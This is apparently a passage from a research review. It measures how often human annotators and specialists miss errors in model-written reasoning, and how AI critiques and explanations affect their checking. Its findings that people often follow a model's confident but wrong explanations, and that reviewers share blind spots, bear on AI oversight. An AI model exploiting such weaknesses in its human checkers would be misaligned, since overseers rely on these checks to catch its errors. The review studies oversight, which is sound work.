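Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which is useful when not everyone reads every chain. Both kappa and alpha equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. When annotators choose among many steps instead of answering yes or no, they rarely agree by chance, so kappa stays close to percentage agreement.

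### Clear mistakes and debatable ones

Tyen and colleagues found the highest agreement, with alpha between 0.979 and 0.998 on their four human-labelled tasks: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction and arithmetic with several operations. They chose these tasks partly because mistakes in them are unambiguous, so the figures reflect agreement when there is little room for dispute.

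In school mathematics, annotators usually agree on the first wrong step when the final answer is wrong. Uesato and colleagues' annotators agreed on it in 92% of the solutions that two people labelled (κ = 0.915). The team had already dropped annotators who agreed with others less than 75% of the time, and it measured agreement on the same solutions it had used to decide whom to drop. The researchers acknowledge that this raises the estimate, but they expect the effect to be small because most annotators either agreed with the others very often or clearly did not. *GRACE* (2023), a paper on steering a model's reasoning as it writes, reports a kappa of 0.93 for two annotators who followed the same instructions on 100 solutions. Because their agreement was so high, the team had only one of them label the 400 solutions in its evaluation.

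Annotators agree much less when the final answer is right. When Uesato and colleagues asked whether such solutions contained any major mistake, two annotators gave the same verdict 87% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. In the researchers' view, a wrong answer usually has a fairly clear-cut cause, whereas a flaw in a solution with the right answer can be subtle. Some flaws are easier to see, as in a problem where a boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet rowed and covers 80 feet. The model writes that the boat takes on 0.2 litres "for every 10 feet" instead of every foot, and later gives 80 × 0.2 as 1.6, yet its final answer is the correct 16. An annotator marked the "10 feet" error as the first wrong step. In another solution, an annotator objected to a blank line before the answer, although the researchers would have called the solution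 correct. The physicists who labelled solutions to Humanity's Last Exam had similar trouble with solutions that reached the right answer but contained an error.

Two annotators seldom flagged the same solution when Uesato and colleagues evaluated ten models on about 200 right-answer solutions each. Averaged over the models, one annotator flagged an error in 8.0% of solutions and both did in 2.4%, so when one annotator objected, the other also objected in about 30% of cases. For the model with the fewest flagged solutions, one annotator flagged 6.8% of solutions and the two never flagged the same one.

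Kappa can be much higher at a similar percentage agreement if flaws are more common. Liang and colleagues had annotators check two sets of answers, and kappa was 0.76 on the harder set and 0.87 on the easier one. If annotators flagged answers in the harder set about as often as the final labels do (37%), 0.76 corresponds to 89% agreement, barely above Uesato and colleagues' 87%. Both kappas measure agreement on whether an answer is correct. Annotators also had to classify the error by the earliest point at which the solution fails, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed on the step itself.

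In ProcessBench, agreement on the first wrong step changes with difficulty. The table gives the share of published solutions on which the first three annotators all agreed.

| Problem set | Average steps, flawed solutions | All three agree, sound solutions | All three agree, flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 5.3 | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| MATH (competitions) | 6.8 | 91.9% | 59.4% |
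| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 | 80.1% | 47.8% |

Annotators can disagree in more ways about a flawed solution than about a correct one, because to agree they have to name the same step rather than just find no error. Harder problems also have longer solutions, so the table doesn't separate the effects of difficulty and length.

All three ProcessBench annotators agreed on 66.7% of flawed grade-school solutions, which is surprisingly low beside the 92% that Uesato and colleagues reported for pairs of annotators. When three people are not unanimous, at most one of the three possible pairs can agree, so the average pair in ProcessBench agreed on at most 66.7 + 33.3 ÷ 3 = 78% of these solutions, despite the annotators' doctoral-level training. On Omni-MATH the limit is 65%. Uesato and colleagues had removed the annotators who disagreed most, and they asked only for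 "major" mistakes, which may have left less room for disagreement. Their model was also older and may have made cruder errors.

Experts can do better at yes-or-no judgements when the tasks have objective standards. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a dataset of responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2, a weaker open model. The models had to write mathematics problems that met set requirements, check claims against evidence, or decide whether a question had an answer. One of 14 faculty members and graduate students labelled each response and another verified the label, which took about six minutes per response.

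To measure how reliable such labels are, the team had experts judge 35 responses for each combination of three tasks and two models. The experts' average F1 score was 95.7 out of 100. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged responses that really are flawed. On the problems GPT-4 had written, experts detected 81.8% of the flawed responses, which corresponds to missing 4 of 22. Across the three tasks, they missed an average of 12% of GPT-4's flawed responses and 1% of Llama 2's. The samples are small, but they suggest that the stronger model's errors were harder to spot.

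### From agreement to accuracy

A simple model can estimate how often annotators are right from how often they agree. In this model, two annotators independently look for the first wrong step in a chain of k steps. Each identifies it with probability p, and otherwise picks one of the other k − 1 steps with equal probability.

Both are right with probability p². Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and in that case the second annotator happens to pick the same wrong step as the first with probability 1/(k − 1). In total:

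agreement = p² + (1 − p)² ÷ (k − 1)

Researchers who study noisy labels often assume that errors are spread evenly in this way. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026), a paper on correcting labels by collecting them again, is a recent example.

Uesato and colleagues' training solutions average about six steps. With k = 6, annotators who are right 80% of the time would agree in 0.64 + 0.04 ÷ 5 = 65% of cases. To work backwards from an observed agreement A, solve the equation for p:

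p = [1 + √((k − 1)(kA − 1))] ÷ k

For A = 0.92, this gives (1 + √22.6) ÷ 6 = 0.96. On these assumptions, the annotators who agreed 92% of the time each named the right step in 96% of solutions and missed it in the other 4%.

ProcessBench offers a way to test the assumptions, because a disputed solution could have up to five readers. If every annotator is right with the same probability p and wrong choices never collect three votes, then:

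- the first three annotators agree with probability p³
- three of four agree, after a fourth joins, with probability 3p³(1 − p)
- three of five agree, after a fifth joins, with probability 6p³(1 − p)²

The share of published solutions that needed only three annotators then implies a p of about 87% for flawed grade-school solutions and 76% for flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Annotators that accurate would have failed to reach three matching votes on only 2% to 10% of flawed solutions, and on fewer sound ones. But Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions their annotators read. Disagreements must have been concentrated in certain solutions, either because the error was much harder to find or because people could reasonably place it at more than one step. A single p for all solutions therefore describes these annotators poorly.

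### Blind spots that annotators share

Annotators may also make the same mistakes, which weakens the inference from agreement to accuracy even more. For example, in one chain in five, both annotators might overlook the real error and name the same later step. On the other chains, each might name the right step 95% of the time, and they might agree in about 90% of cases. Their overall agreement would be 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 = 92%, the same as Uesato and colleagues observed. But each would name the right step in only 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of chains, while the formula would still give an accuracy of 96%.

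If annotators' errors are not independent, agreement gives only an upper limit on accuracy. When two annotators name different steps, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree 8% of the time, their average error rate is at least 4%. Agreement gives no lower limit on accuracy because both annotators could be wrong every time they agree.

Two annotators may make the same mistake, since they often have the same training, instructions and reference solution. If the reference solution is wrong or skips a difficult point, it can mislead both of them. A fluent false step may also look convincing to most people.

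In Tyen and colleagues' arithmetic chains, most annotators may have missed the same errors while still agreeing closely with each other (alpha was 0.984). Of the 300 chains, 255 end in a wrong answer, but the final labels place a mistake in only 238, so at least 17 chains with a wrong answer are labeled "no mistake". Some of these may contain no error, because the researchers checked answers by exact match and could have rejected a correct answer in an unexpected format.

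Yes-or-no verdicts are harder still to interpret, because an objection from one annotator could be a detection that the other missed or a false alarm that the other avoided. Let π be the share of solutions that are flawed, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, with the annotators again independent. One annotator flags a share πd + (1 − π)f of solutions, and both flag a share πd² + (1 − π)f². Uesato and colleagues' results for right answers put these shares at 8.0% and 2.4%, which gives two equations for three unknowns. Very different annotators fit them:

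| | Flawed solutions | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false alarms | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| No misses | 2% | 0% | 6% |

The truth probably lies between these extremes. Some objections were false alarms, such as the one to the blank line, and 27% seems a high rate of flawed reasoning for grade-school solutions with correct answers. But the agreement figures alone don't rule out even a 70% miss rate.

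Researchers could settle such questions by having specialists recheck a random sample of labels, including those on which annotators agreed. The available estimate for PRM800K is rough. *VersaPRM* (2025), a paper on step labels outside mathematics, puts the dataset's accuracy at around 80%, citing a GitHub discussion, but does not specify whether that means 80% of steps or of whole solutions. If the figure means that labellers found the first wrong step 80% of the time, two labellers would have agreed on about 65% of six-step chains.

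*VersaPRM* rechecked a sample of its labels, which a language model had produced with access to the correct answer. People agreed with 83% of the "sound" labels and 70% of the "flawed" ones. The sample of 30 sound chains and 60 flawed ones is too small to establish that the automatic labels are nearly as good as PRM800K's human ones.

### What happens to the disputed solutions

All these teams removed some of their data before publishing or using it.

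| Dataset | What the researchers removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Labels by annotators who often disagreed with others; ambiguous problems | About 20% |
| Lightman and colleagues | Test questions; solutions that labellers could not finish | About 26% of solutions |
| Zheng and colleagues | Solutions without three matching labels out of five | About 30% |
| Sun and colleagues | Solutions without a majority after discussion | About 15% |
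| Kamoi and colleagues | Responses with subjective errors or errors outside the four chosen categories | 3.8% |
| Liang and colleagues | Labels by annotators below 90% accuracy; items with several unrelated errors | Not reported |

Requiring annotators to agree is worthwhile because a benchmark with wrong labels penalises models for correct answers, and consensus removes many of those labels. If five annotators work independently and each is right 76% of the time on a nine-step chain, the chance that three of them choose the same wrong step is about 0.2%. Shared blind spots would raise that figure, but consensus labels should still be much better than one person's.

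The same filtering makes human checking look more reliable than it is. For example, an annotator might find the first wrong step 95% of the time in 70 flawed solutions but only half the time in 30 harder ones, for a failure rate of 18.5% over all 100. If annotators disagree so much about the harder 30 that the researchers discard them, the same annotator's failure rate on the published solutions is 5%.

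In ProcessBench, the first three annotators agreed on about 66% of the published solutions. They disagreed on nearly all of the solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded, so their agreement rate across all the solutions they read is closer to 46%.

Zheng and colleagues also dropped solutions with a wrong final answer in which the annotators had agreed there was no error. These made up less than 1% of cases, mostly on olympiad-level problems. Unless the reference answer was wrong, the annotators had all missed an error in each of these solutions. Sun and colleagues applied the same rule. The rule doesn't catch errors that annotators miss in solutions with the right final answer, so those solutions stay in the dataset labeled "correct".

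Discussion also hides some of the disagreement in *LSR-Ben*. Sun and colleagues report that all three annotators agreed on 76.4% of the published solutions, although their figures for the nine subject areas average 81%. Both figures measure agreement after the annotators had read one another's reasons. The formula for independent annotators therefore does not apply, because one annotator can persuade the other two to make the same mistake.

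Screening similarly narrows the group of annotators. Of Uesato and colleagues' 91 candidates, 21 passed the test, and 17 still had labels in the training data after the team removed those who often disagreed. The 92% agreement rate therefore describes fewer than one in five applicants.

Researchers still use these consensus labels to judge new models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) uses ProcessBench to test a new method for evaluating reasoning steps. A high score means that the method matches human consensus on solutions where annotators reached one. The score does not cover the 30% on which annotators disagreed, although someone checking a model's work on hard mathematics will encounter solutions like those too.

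## Specialists checking physics, medicine, law and proofs

Specialists should miss fewer errors than other readers because they know the subject. The cleanest test is to give specialists and beginners the same flawed arguments. Mathematics educators have done this with proofs written by people, but researchers do not seem to have done it with reasoning written by models. Most studies of specialists include no beginners, and their material is usually harder than the school arithmetic that students and contractors checked.

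### Older experiments on proofs and journal papers

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) gave six short purported proofs to 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 research mathematicians at the same British university. Participants read the proofs on a screen, with no time limit, and judged each one valid or invalid. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs that contained clear mistakes, but the students did not, and the difference was statistically significant for each of the three.

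Greater strictness alone would not easily explain this result, because stricter mathematicians should also have rejected the other three proofs, whose validity was debatable, more often than the students did. The two groups did not differ significantly on those proofs, although a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small. The mathematicians also did not take significantly longer. Eye tracking showed that they spent 45% of their time on formulas, compared with 55% for the students, and looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often. Inglis and Alcock interpret these eye movements as attempts to work out the unstated reason why one line follows from another.

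Expertise helped the mathematicians with plain mistakes, but they disagreed about the debatable proofs. They split six to six on whether one proof was valid. One mathematician objected that it relied on "the properties of e" without saying which definition of e it used, and another thought it was probably valid but had many assumptions "hidden under the hood". Some may have seen a problem that others missed, or they may have had different standards for how much a proof can leave out.

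Beginners who reject a flawed proof often do so for a bad reason. In an earlier study of how mathematicians validate proofs, Weber (2008) describes an experiment in which 13 mathematics students assessed a flawed proof in real analysis. Seven accepted it, and only two of the six who rejected it gave a legitimate mathematical reason. Counting only verdicts gives a miss rate of 54%, but 85% of the students failed to identify a real flaw.

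Expertise helped less in a much larger experiment on medical papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent papers with planted errors to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. They randomly assigned the reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to a control group. On average, reviewers found fewer than three of the nine major errors in the first paper, missing about 70%. Training made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later concluded from ten studies that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors.

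The reviewers' task was harder in some ways than the mathematicians'. Reviewers who find two or three of a paper's nine major errors already have good grounds to reject it, so they may stop looking or leave any others out of the report. The 70% is a share of errors, not of papers. In a study of yes-or-no verdicts, rejecting the paper after finding two of the nine errors would count as a detection.

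### Physicists looking for the first false step

The physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected are closer to what specialists now have to check, because frontier models wrote them in 2026 and none of the errors were planted. Before the main study, the lead author labelled nine solutions as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently labelled 18 solutions to six other questions.

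| Judgement | Pairs of annotators who agreed |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 93.0% |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 85.9% |
| Which step contains the first error, exactly | 43.4% |
| Which step contains the first error, within one step | 64.3% |

Using the formula that links agreement to accuracy, 43.4% agreement on a chain of seven steps gives a rough estimate that each annotator found the right step 64% of the time. The estimate barely changes with the number of steps, rising to 65% for a chain of twelve. It depends more on the formula's other assumptions, above all that annotators are equally accurate, make errors independently and spread their wrong choices evenly. It also assumes that the 43.4% covers only pairs in which both annotators named a step.

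Wrong choices do not seem to be spread evenly across the steps. About 21% of pairs chose neighbouring steps, whereas an even spread would produce about 16% in a seven-step chain and less in a longer one. If annotators who were wrong always chose a step next to the right one, they would agree by chance more often, and the 43.4% agreement rate would imply an accuracy of about 59%. But Yeadon and colleagues found that two adjacent steps were often both defensible as the first error. Some of the apparent inaccuracy therefore comes from annotators choosing different defensible steps, and an annotator who is one step off has usually noticed the problem.

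The annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and drops it. Yeadon and colleagues used the pilot to settle how to treat such passages, so agreement may have been higher in the main study. They could not measure agreement there because nearly every solution had only one human annotator.

They could, however, compare the physicists' labels with an independent set made by AI. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled each solution, GPT-5.5 argued against the label, and Claude replied. Claude gave a final verdict after seeing a separate label from GPT-5.5. On the 174 solutions that physicists had also labelled, the human and AI labels agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the answer was correct and 79.3% of the time on whether there was an error. When both labels specified a step, it was the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance.

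That match rate doesn't show which side was wrong when the two disagreed. If the AI labels were always right, the physicists found the right step in 51% of these solutions. If the AI labels were right 80% of the time, with independent and evenly spread mistakes, the physicists were right about 63% of the time. It is also possible that the physicists were always right and the AI labels were right 51% of the time.

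Disputes were much more common when a flawed solution reached the right answer. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 such solutions (67%), but for only 26 of the other 213 (12%). Most of the errors in those 24 were minor slips that count only under strict rules, so not every dispute means that someone overlooked an error.

In one of the two solutions with a broken argument for the answer itself, the task was to count the values in a certain set that lie below 14. The model's solution included an argument that two of these values must be exactly equal, but they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still right. A physicist who only compares the count with the answer key will miss the flaw, and has to question the claim that the two values are equal to find it.

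Yeadon and colleagues showed experimentally that answer keys affect how models check reasoning. Eight models reviewed the solutions with and without the correct answer. Having it raised their detection rate by 30 percentage points on solutions with a wrong answer, but gave no measurable benefit on flawed solutions that reached the right answer. When the researchers told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of those solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. Nobody has tried this on physicists. But specialists often work from a key too, and Yeadon and colleagues found that the key was wrong for about one question in six.

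### Clinicians and a model that was usually wrong

The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* worked without seeing the answer key, and they had far more time than most evaluators. For the medical part, Recchia and colleagues took 319 five-option questions from MedQA, an American collection of medical exam questions. They chose the questions so that a January 2024 version of GPT-4 gave the key's answer to only 64 (20%). Two clinicians read the model's long explanation of each answer, gave their own answer and described any faults. They could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question.

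One clinician, a medical resident, answered all 319 questions, matching the model's answers 63% of the time and the key's 52% of the time. The second opinion came from a pool of nine clinicians, mostly British general practitioners, whose answers matched the model's and the key's equally often, at 54%. The model agreed with the key on only 64 questions. Even if the clinicians gave the shared answer on all 64, the resident must have given the model's answer on at least 137 of the 255 questions marked wrong by the key (54%), and the pool on at least 108 (42%).

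There are good reasons to doubt the answer key behind these miss rates, which would be alarming if the key were reliable. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the key's answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of these questions may have been hard, that the key may have been wrong, or that British and American practice may differ.

The way they selected questions makes a wrong key more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a collection of 1,000 questions has 30 wrong keys and that the model gives the true answer 85% of the time. It will contradict about 26 wrong keys by answering correctly and about 146 sound keys by answering incorrectly. Wrong keys then account for 15% of its apparent errors but only 3% of the collection. Any search for questions that a good model "fails" will collect wrong keys in this way. Wrong keys are not rare in specialist material. According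 to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a review of 350 problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, found errors in 42% of them.

For the last 170 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did poorly on this set and got only 20% right according to the key. The resident's agreement with the model fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, and agreement with the key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The pool hardly changed, matching the model 53.7% of the time before the warning and 54.1% after it. The only evidence that the warning had an effect therefore comes from one person, who had also practiced on 149 questions by then. A clinician who fully believed the 20% figure would have needed strong evidence to agree with the model on more than half of the questions, as the resident still did, but may reasonably have trusted a half-hour investigation over a general statistic.

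To reduce doubts about the answer key, Recchia and colleagues set aside the 97 questions and had more clinicians judge the remaining 222. These clinicians accepted 55.6% of the model's wrong answers and rejected 8.1% of its right ones (d′ = 1.26). High-school graduates who judged engineering exam answers without seeing any reasoning accepted a similar share of wrong answers, 54%, but they also rejected 40% of the right ones, so their d′ was only 0.16. The clinicians were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they accepted about the same share of wrong answers because they were more willing to accept answers in general.

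The clinicians also had trouble explaining what was wrong. A language model judged that their description of the problem matched the original clinician's in 34% of 125 flawed answers. Two models from early 2025, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, missed only about 22% of the wrong answers on the same questions. The questions had been chosen to make an older GPT-4 version fail, so this selection disadvantaged the two newer models less.

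### One sentence at a time in law, surgery and Lojban

In another part of *FindTheFlaws*, specialists reviewed every sentence of an argument instead of giving one verdict. Two OpenAI models from March 2023 wrote arguments for both answers to 113 two-option questions, so half of the arguments defended the wrong answer. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language with formal rules. Three American lawyers reviewed each legal argument, two clinicians reviewed the surgical ones, and two experienced Lojban speakers reviewed the Lojban ones.

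| Subject | Reviewers per sentence | Sentences | Flagged by exactly one | Flagged by two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 3 | 268 | 45 (17%) | 104 (39%) |
| Evidence law | 3 | 254 | 58 (23%) | 92 (36%) |
| Surgery | 2 | 2,383 | 479 (20%) | 598 (25%) |
| Lojban | 2 | 1,938 | 308 (16%) | 1,102 (57%) |

Suppose, as one extreme, that none of these flags was a false alarm and that two equally good reviewers worked independently. In surgery, each would have flagged the 598 shared sentences plus half of the 479 that only one reviewer flagged, or about 838 in all. The other reviewer caught 598 of those, or 71%, which implies a miss rate of 29%. The same calculation gives a miss rate of 12% for Lojban. False alarms among the sentences flagged by only one reviewer would lower these estimates, and flaws that both reviewers overlooked would raise them.

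Even the Lojban specialists disagreed about whether some questions had a correct answer. A computer program had confirmed that one of the two sentences in each question was grammatical, but the second reviewer argued that neither could be correct in 18 of the 48 questions. The first reviewer, who had chaired the committee that defines the language, replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether the rule behind this objection makes a sentence ungrammatical.

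Recchia and colleagues discarded the sentences with only one flag and asked new specialists to check a sample of the rest. For surgery, they combined the votes of three clinicians, while a single expert judged each sentence in law and Lojban. The table lists these results beside those for whole medical answers.

| Checked by | Material | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Flaws correctly described |
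|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician | Whole answers to hard exam questions | 55.6% | 8.1% | 1.26 | 34% |
| Three clinicians, majority vote | Sentences on surgery | 10.3% | 8.5% | 2.64 | 85% |
| One lawyer | Sentences on law | 18.4% | 3.6% | 2.70 | 59% |
| One Lojban expert | Sentences on Lojban | 13.3% | 1.2% | 3.37 | 87% |

Clinicians have both the highest and the lowest miss rates in this table, so their profession cannot explain the difference. The surgical reviewers had the advantage of judging one sentence at a time, in arguments by older models, and pooling their votes. The researchers had also removed every sentence on which the first two reviewers disagreed, which was 36 of the 204 in a surgical sample. The 10.3% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on 4 misses among 39 flawed sentences.

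Specialists and non-specialists are hard to compare across studies because researchers give experts harder material, since easy material would waste their time. The programmers who missed about 2% of the bugs in short programs did far better than the clinicians, but they had exact specifications and could run the code. The clinicians would presumably have missed very little in the baker's sums, while undergraduates checking the medical answers would probably have been guessing.

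*FindTheFlaws* also includes two sets of science and mathematics solutions, whose "expert baselines" for locating the first error come from a language model rather than from experts. Recchia and colleagues gave the model the correct and the flawed solution, labelled as such, and asked it to describe the first error. The baseline is how often its description matched the one in the dataset: 73.8% for GPQA Diamond Plus (191 graduate-level science questions) and 92.6% for Modified TheoremQA (95 questions from mathematics, science, engineering and finance). The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to the appendix, but o3-mini according to a figure caption.

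The team wanted to know how much reasonable readers might disagree about where the first error is, even when they know the right solution. On GPQA, the model and the specialists who had revised the flawed solutions placed the error differently in about a quarter of cases, though some of those differences may be the model's mistakes. The researchers did not measure how often a specialist overlooks an error without help in either set.

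### Mathematicians grading proofs by models

The largest measurement of specialists checking model-written arguments comes from competition mathematics. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade 5,062 proofs that six models from 2025 wrote for 1,010 problems. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, with an official solution to refer to when one was available. Two judges independently graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them.

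Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from the 90.4% agreement rate that each judge is wrong 5% of the time. Their equation, 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², gives the chance that two judges agree when choosing between two options, where p is each judge's error rate.

This estimate treats misses and false alarms as equally common, but the researchers report that most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error, so the miss rate is higher than 5%. Judges rejected about 57% of the proofs in the whole corpus. Out of 1,000 proofs, each judge would therefore reject about 570, and two judges would disagree on 96, each rejecting 48 that the other accepted. If every rejection was right, each judge missed 48 of the 570 flawed proofs that the other caught, a miss rate of 8.4%. A few false alarms among the disagreements would lower this rate somewhat.

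Flaws that both judges overlooked would raise the estimate. After the first several hundred proofs, both judges could read a summary by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, that listed possible problems without giving a verdict. O4-mini had written almost a third of the proofs, and Dekoninck and colleagues found that it was worse at judging its own proofs than those of other models. If the judges relied on its list, they may have overlooked the same errors it did. The researchers found no significant change in how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts when they had the summaries, which makes a large effect unlikely. The judges could also decline to grade a proof that was too convoluted, so the least readable proofs may be missing from the estimate.

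These judges did much better than the clinicians and the physicists. The proofs were difficult by ordinary standards, but about 84% of the problems were at high-school level, and the judges had spent years on problems of exactly this type. They also worked from written guidelines on how many omissions a correct proof could contain. The team had refined these guidelines during a pilot in which judges graded about 300 proofs.

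Graders agree less when the problems come from research. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proof problems, mathematicians regraded answers to 43 questions, giving 144 comparisons between pairs of graders. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. When they scored overall progress from 0 to 3, they gave the same score 56.2% of the time. Physics annotators similarly agreed on 93% of final answers but agreed less about the reasoning. The benchmark's ordinary graders may be more reliable, because they grade questions in their own specialty.

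The rules for counting disagreements can hide small misses. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts marked proofs from 0 to 7, and the researchers flagged a disagreement only if two marks differed by more than one point. If one expert takes off a point for a flaw that the other overlooked, the pair still counts as agreeing. Looser instructions, by contrast, lower agreement. For *NaturalProver* (2022), an early system for writing proofs, annotators answered broader questions about correctness and usefulness, and their overall agreement was only slightly better than chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.24).

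### When a machine checks after the specialists

By 2025, models could judge competition proofs about as well as the olympiad judges. On 292 proofs from the corpus, GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% by majority vote over five attempts. The two judges had matched each other 90.4% of the time. At this level of accuracy, disagreements between a model and a person can reveal the person's errors as well as the model's. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions and suggests that the grader detected fine points that people might overlook. But the grader also missed some high-level logical errors and marked unconventional proofs too low.

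*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared the verdicts of AI judges and human graders on 1,000 proofs. The two disagreed on 121, and in 76 of these the human passed a proof that the AI judges failed. GPT-5.5 reviewed 15 of the 76 without knowing who had given which verdict, and it sided with the AI judges on 8. If the same proportion held for all 76, the graders would have wrongly passed about 40 of the 1,000 proofs. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 15 cases and GPT-5.5 can be wrong too. It also excludes flaws that both the graders and the AI judges missed.

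According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an AI checker called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven AI-generated preprints on central problems that OpenAI had released. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived revision. The paper does not specify whether people or models did the internal review, or how many other mistakes it had caught, so the result does not give a miss rate for mathematicians.

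Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of another group of OpenAI proofs, for ten results that the company announced on 1 August 2026. They found that no confirmed substantive error remained in a principal result. An audit of reviews can't reveal an error that every reviewer missed, so they also considered evidence that doesn't depend on careful reading, including computer-checked versions of the proofs and later work that builds on the results. For one chapter, other researchers have since proved a stronger theorem.

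## Checking with and without a critique or debate

A critique can help an evaluator find an error by pointing to a place in the text, but it can also report an error that isn't there or omit one that is. Programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote fuller reviews than those who worked alone, but no fuller than CriticGPT's own. Other researchers have made similar comparisons with summaries, factual claims and exam questions. For each experiment, it matters whether evaluators with help missed fewer errors, whether they raised more false alarms, whether they did better than the model alone, and what happened when the help was wrong.

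### Longer lists of complaints

For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained an OpenAI language model to criticise summaries, each covering one aspect of a text. In one example, the summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game. Readers can check such a summary by comparing it with the text, without following a chain of inferences, so the results may not carry over to multi-step reasoning.

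Labellers reviewed summaries written by the model, by people trying to write good ones, and by people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Labellers wrote as many criticisms of each summary as they could, with no time limit. In half of the conditions, they also saw up to eight critiques by the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

Labellers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more faults. The share of model-written summaries that they criticised at all rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These figures don't show that misses fell, because nobody had established which summaries were flawed. If all of them were, the miss rate fell from 46% to 22%, but if the additional criticised summaries were all sound, the critiques added only false alarms. The model wrote critiques even of perfect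 summaries, and the largest increase in faults found was in minor ones.

The deliberately misleading summaries provide a better test. Their authors recorded the flaw they had hidden and later checked whether the labellers had found it. Labellers working alone found it 27% of the time and those with critiques 45% of the time, so the miss rate fell from 73% to 55%. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 4 to 32 percentage points. (The paper's introduction describes the increase as 50%, but 45 is two-thirds more than 27.)

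Invalid criticisms also became more common with help. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged a similar share of the criticisms valid, 73% without help and 71% with it, but labellers listed more criticisms when they had help. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Labellers with help also found slightly more valid faults that the writers had not planned, 0.24 per summary compared with 0.18, but that difference is smaller than its standard error.

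The experiment did not test the model alone, so it is unclear whether labellers improved on its list of critiques. They edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. In separate tests, Saunders and colleagues found signs that even their larger models could recognise poor answers without being able to describe the fault. An evaluator who depends on such a model for critiques will miss those faults too.

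### Explanations that are wrong

An explanation that defends a wrong answer can do more damage than a critic that overlooks a flaw, which leaves the evaluator no worse informed than before. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims, half of them false, came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool others.

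Each person judged 20 claims with one kind of help. Some saw an explanation, including a verdict, from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT in mid-2023. Others saw ten Wikipedia passages, both the passages and the explanation, or two arguments by the model, one for each side. The model's verdicts were right 78% of the time. The table splits everyone's results by whether the model's verdict on the claim was right, even for people who never saw that verdict.

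| Shown with the claim | Human accuracy, model right | Human accuracy, model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | about 69% |

The last two overall figures are calculated from the other columns. The explanation and the passages helped about equally overall, and people who read the explanation needed one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the model's verdict was wrong, they followed it 65% of the time. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they do not seem to have become suspicious.

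Each group judged only about 70 claims on which the model was wrong. The fall from 49% with no help to 35% with an explanation is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it is less certain than the paper suggests. The evidence that explanations did worse than passages on these claims is somewhat stronger.

When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The model called the claim false, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader can spot that contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes, but a false explanation that is consistent doesn't contain this kind of clue.

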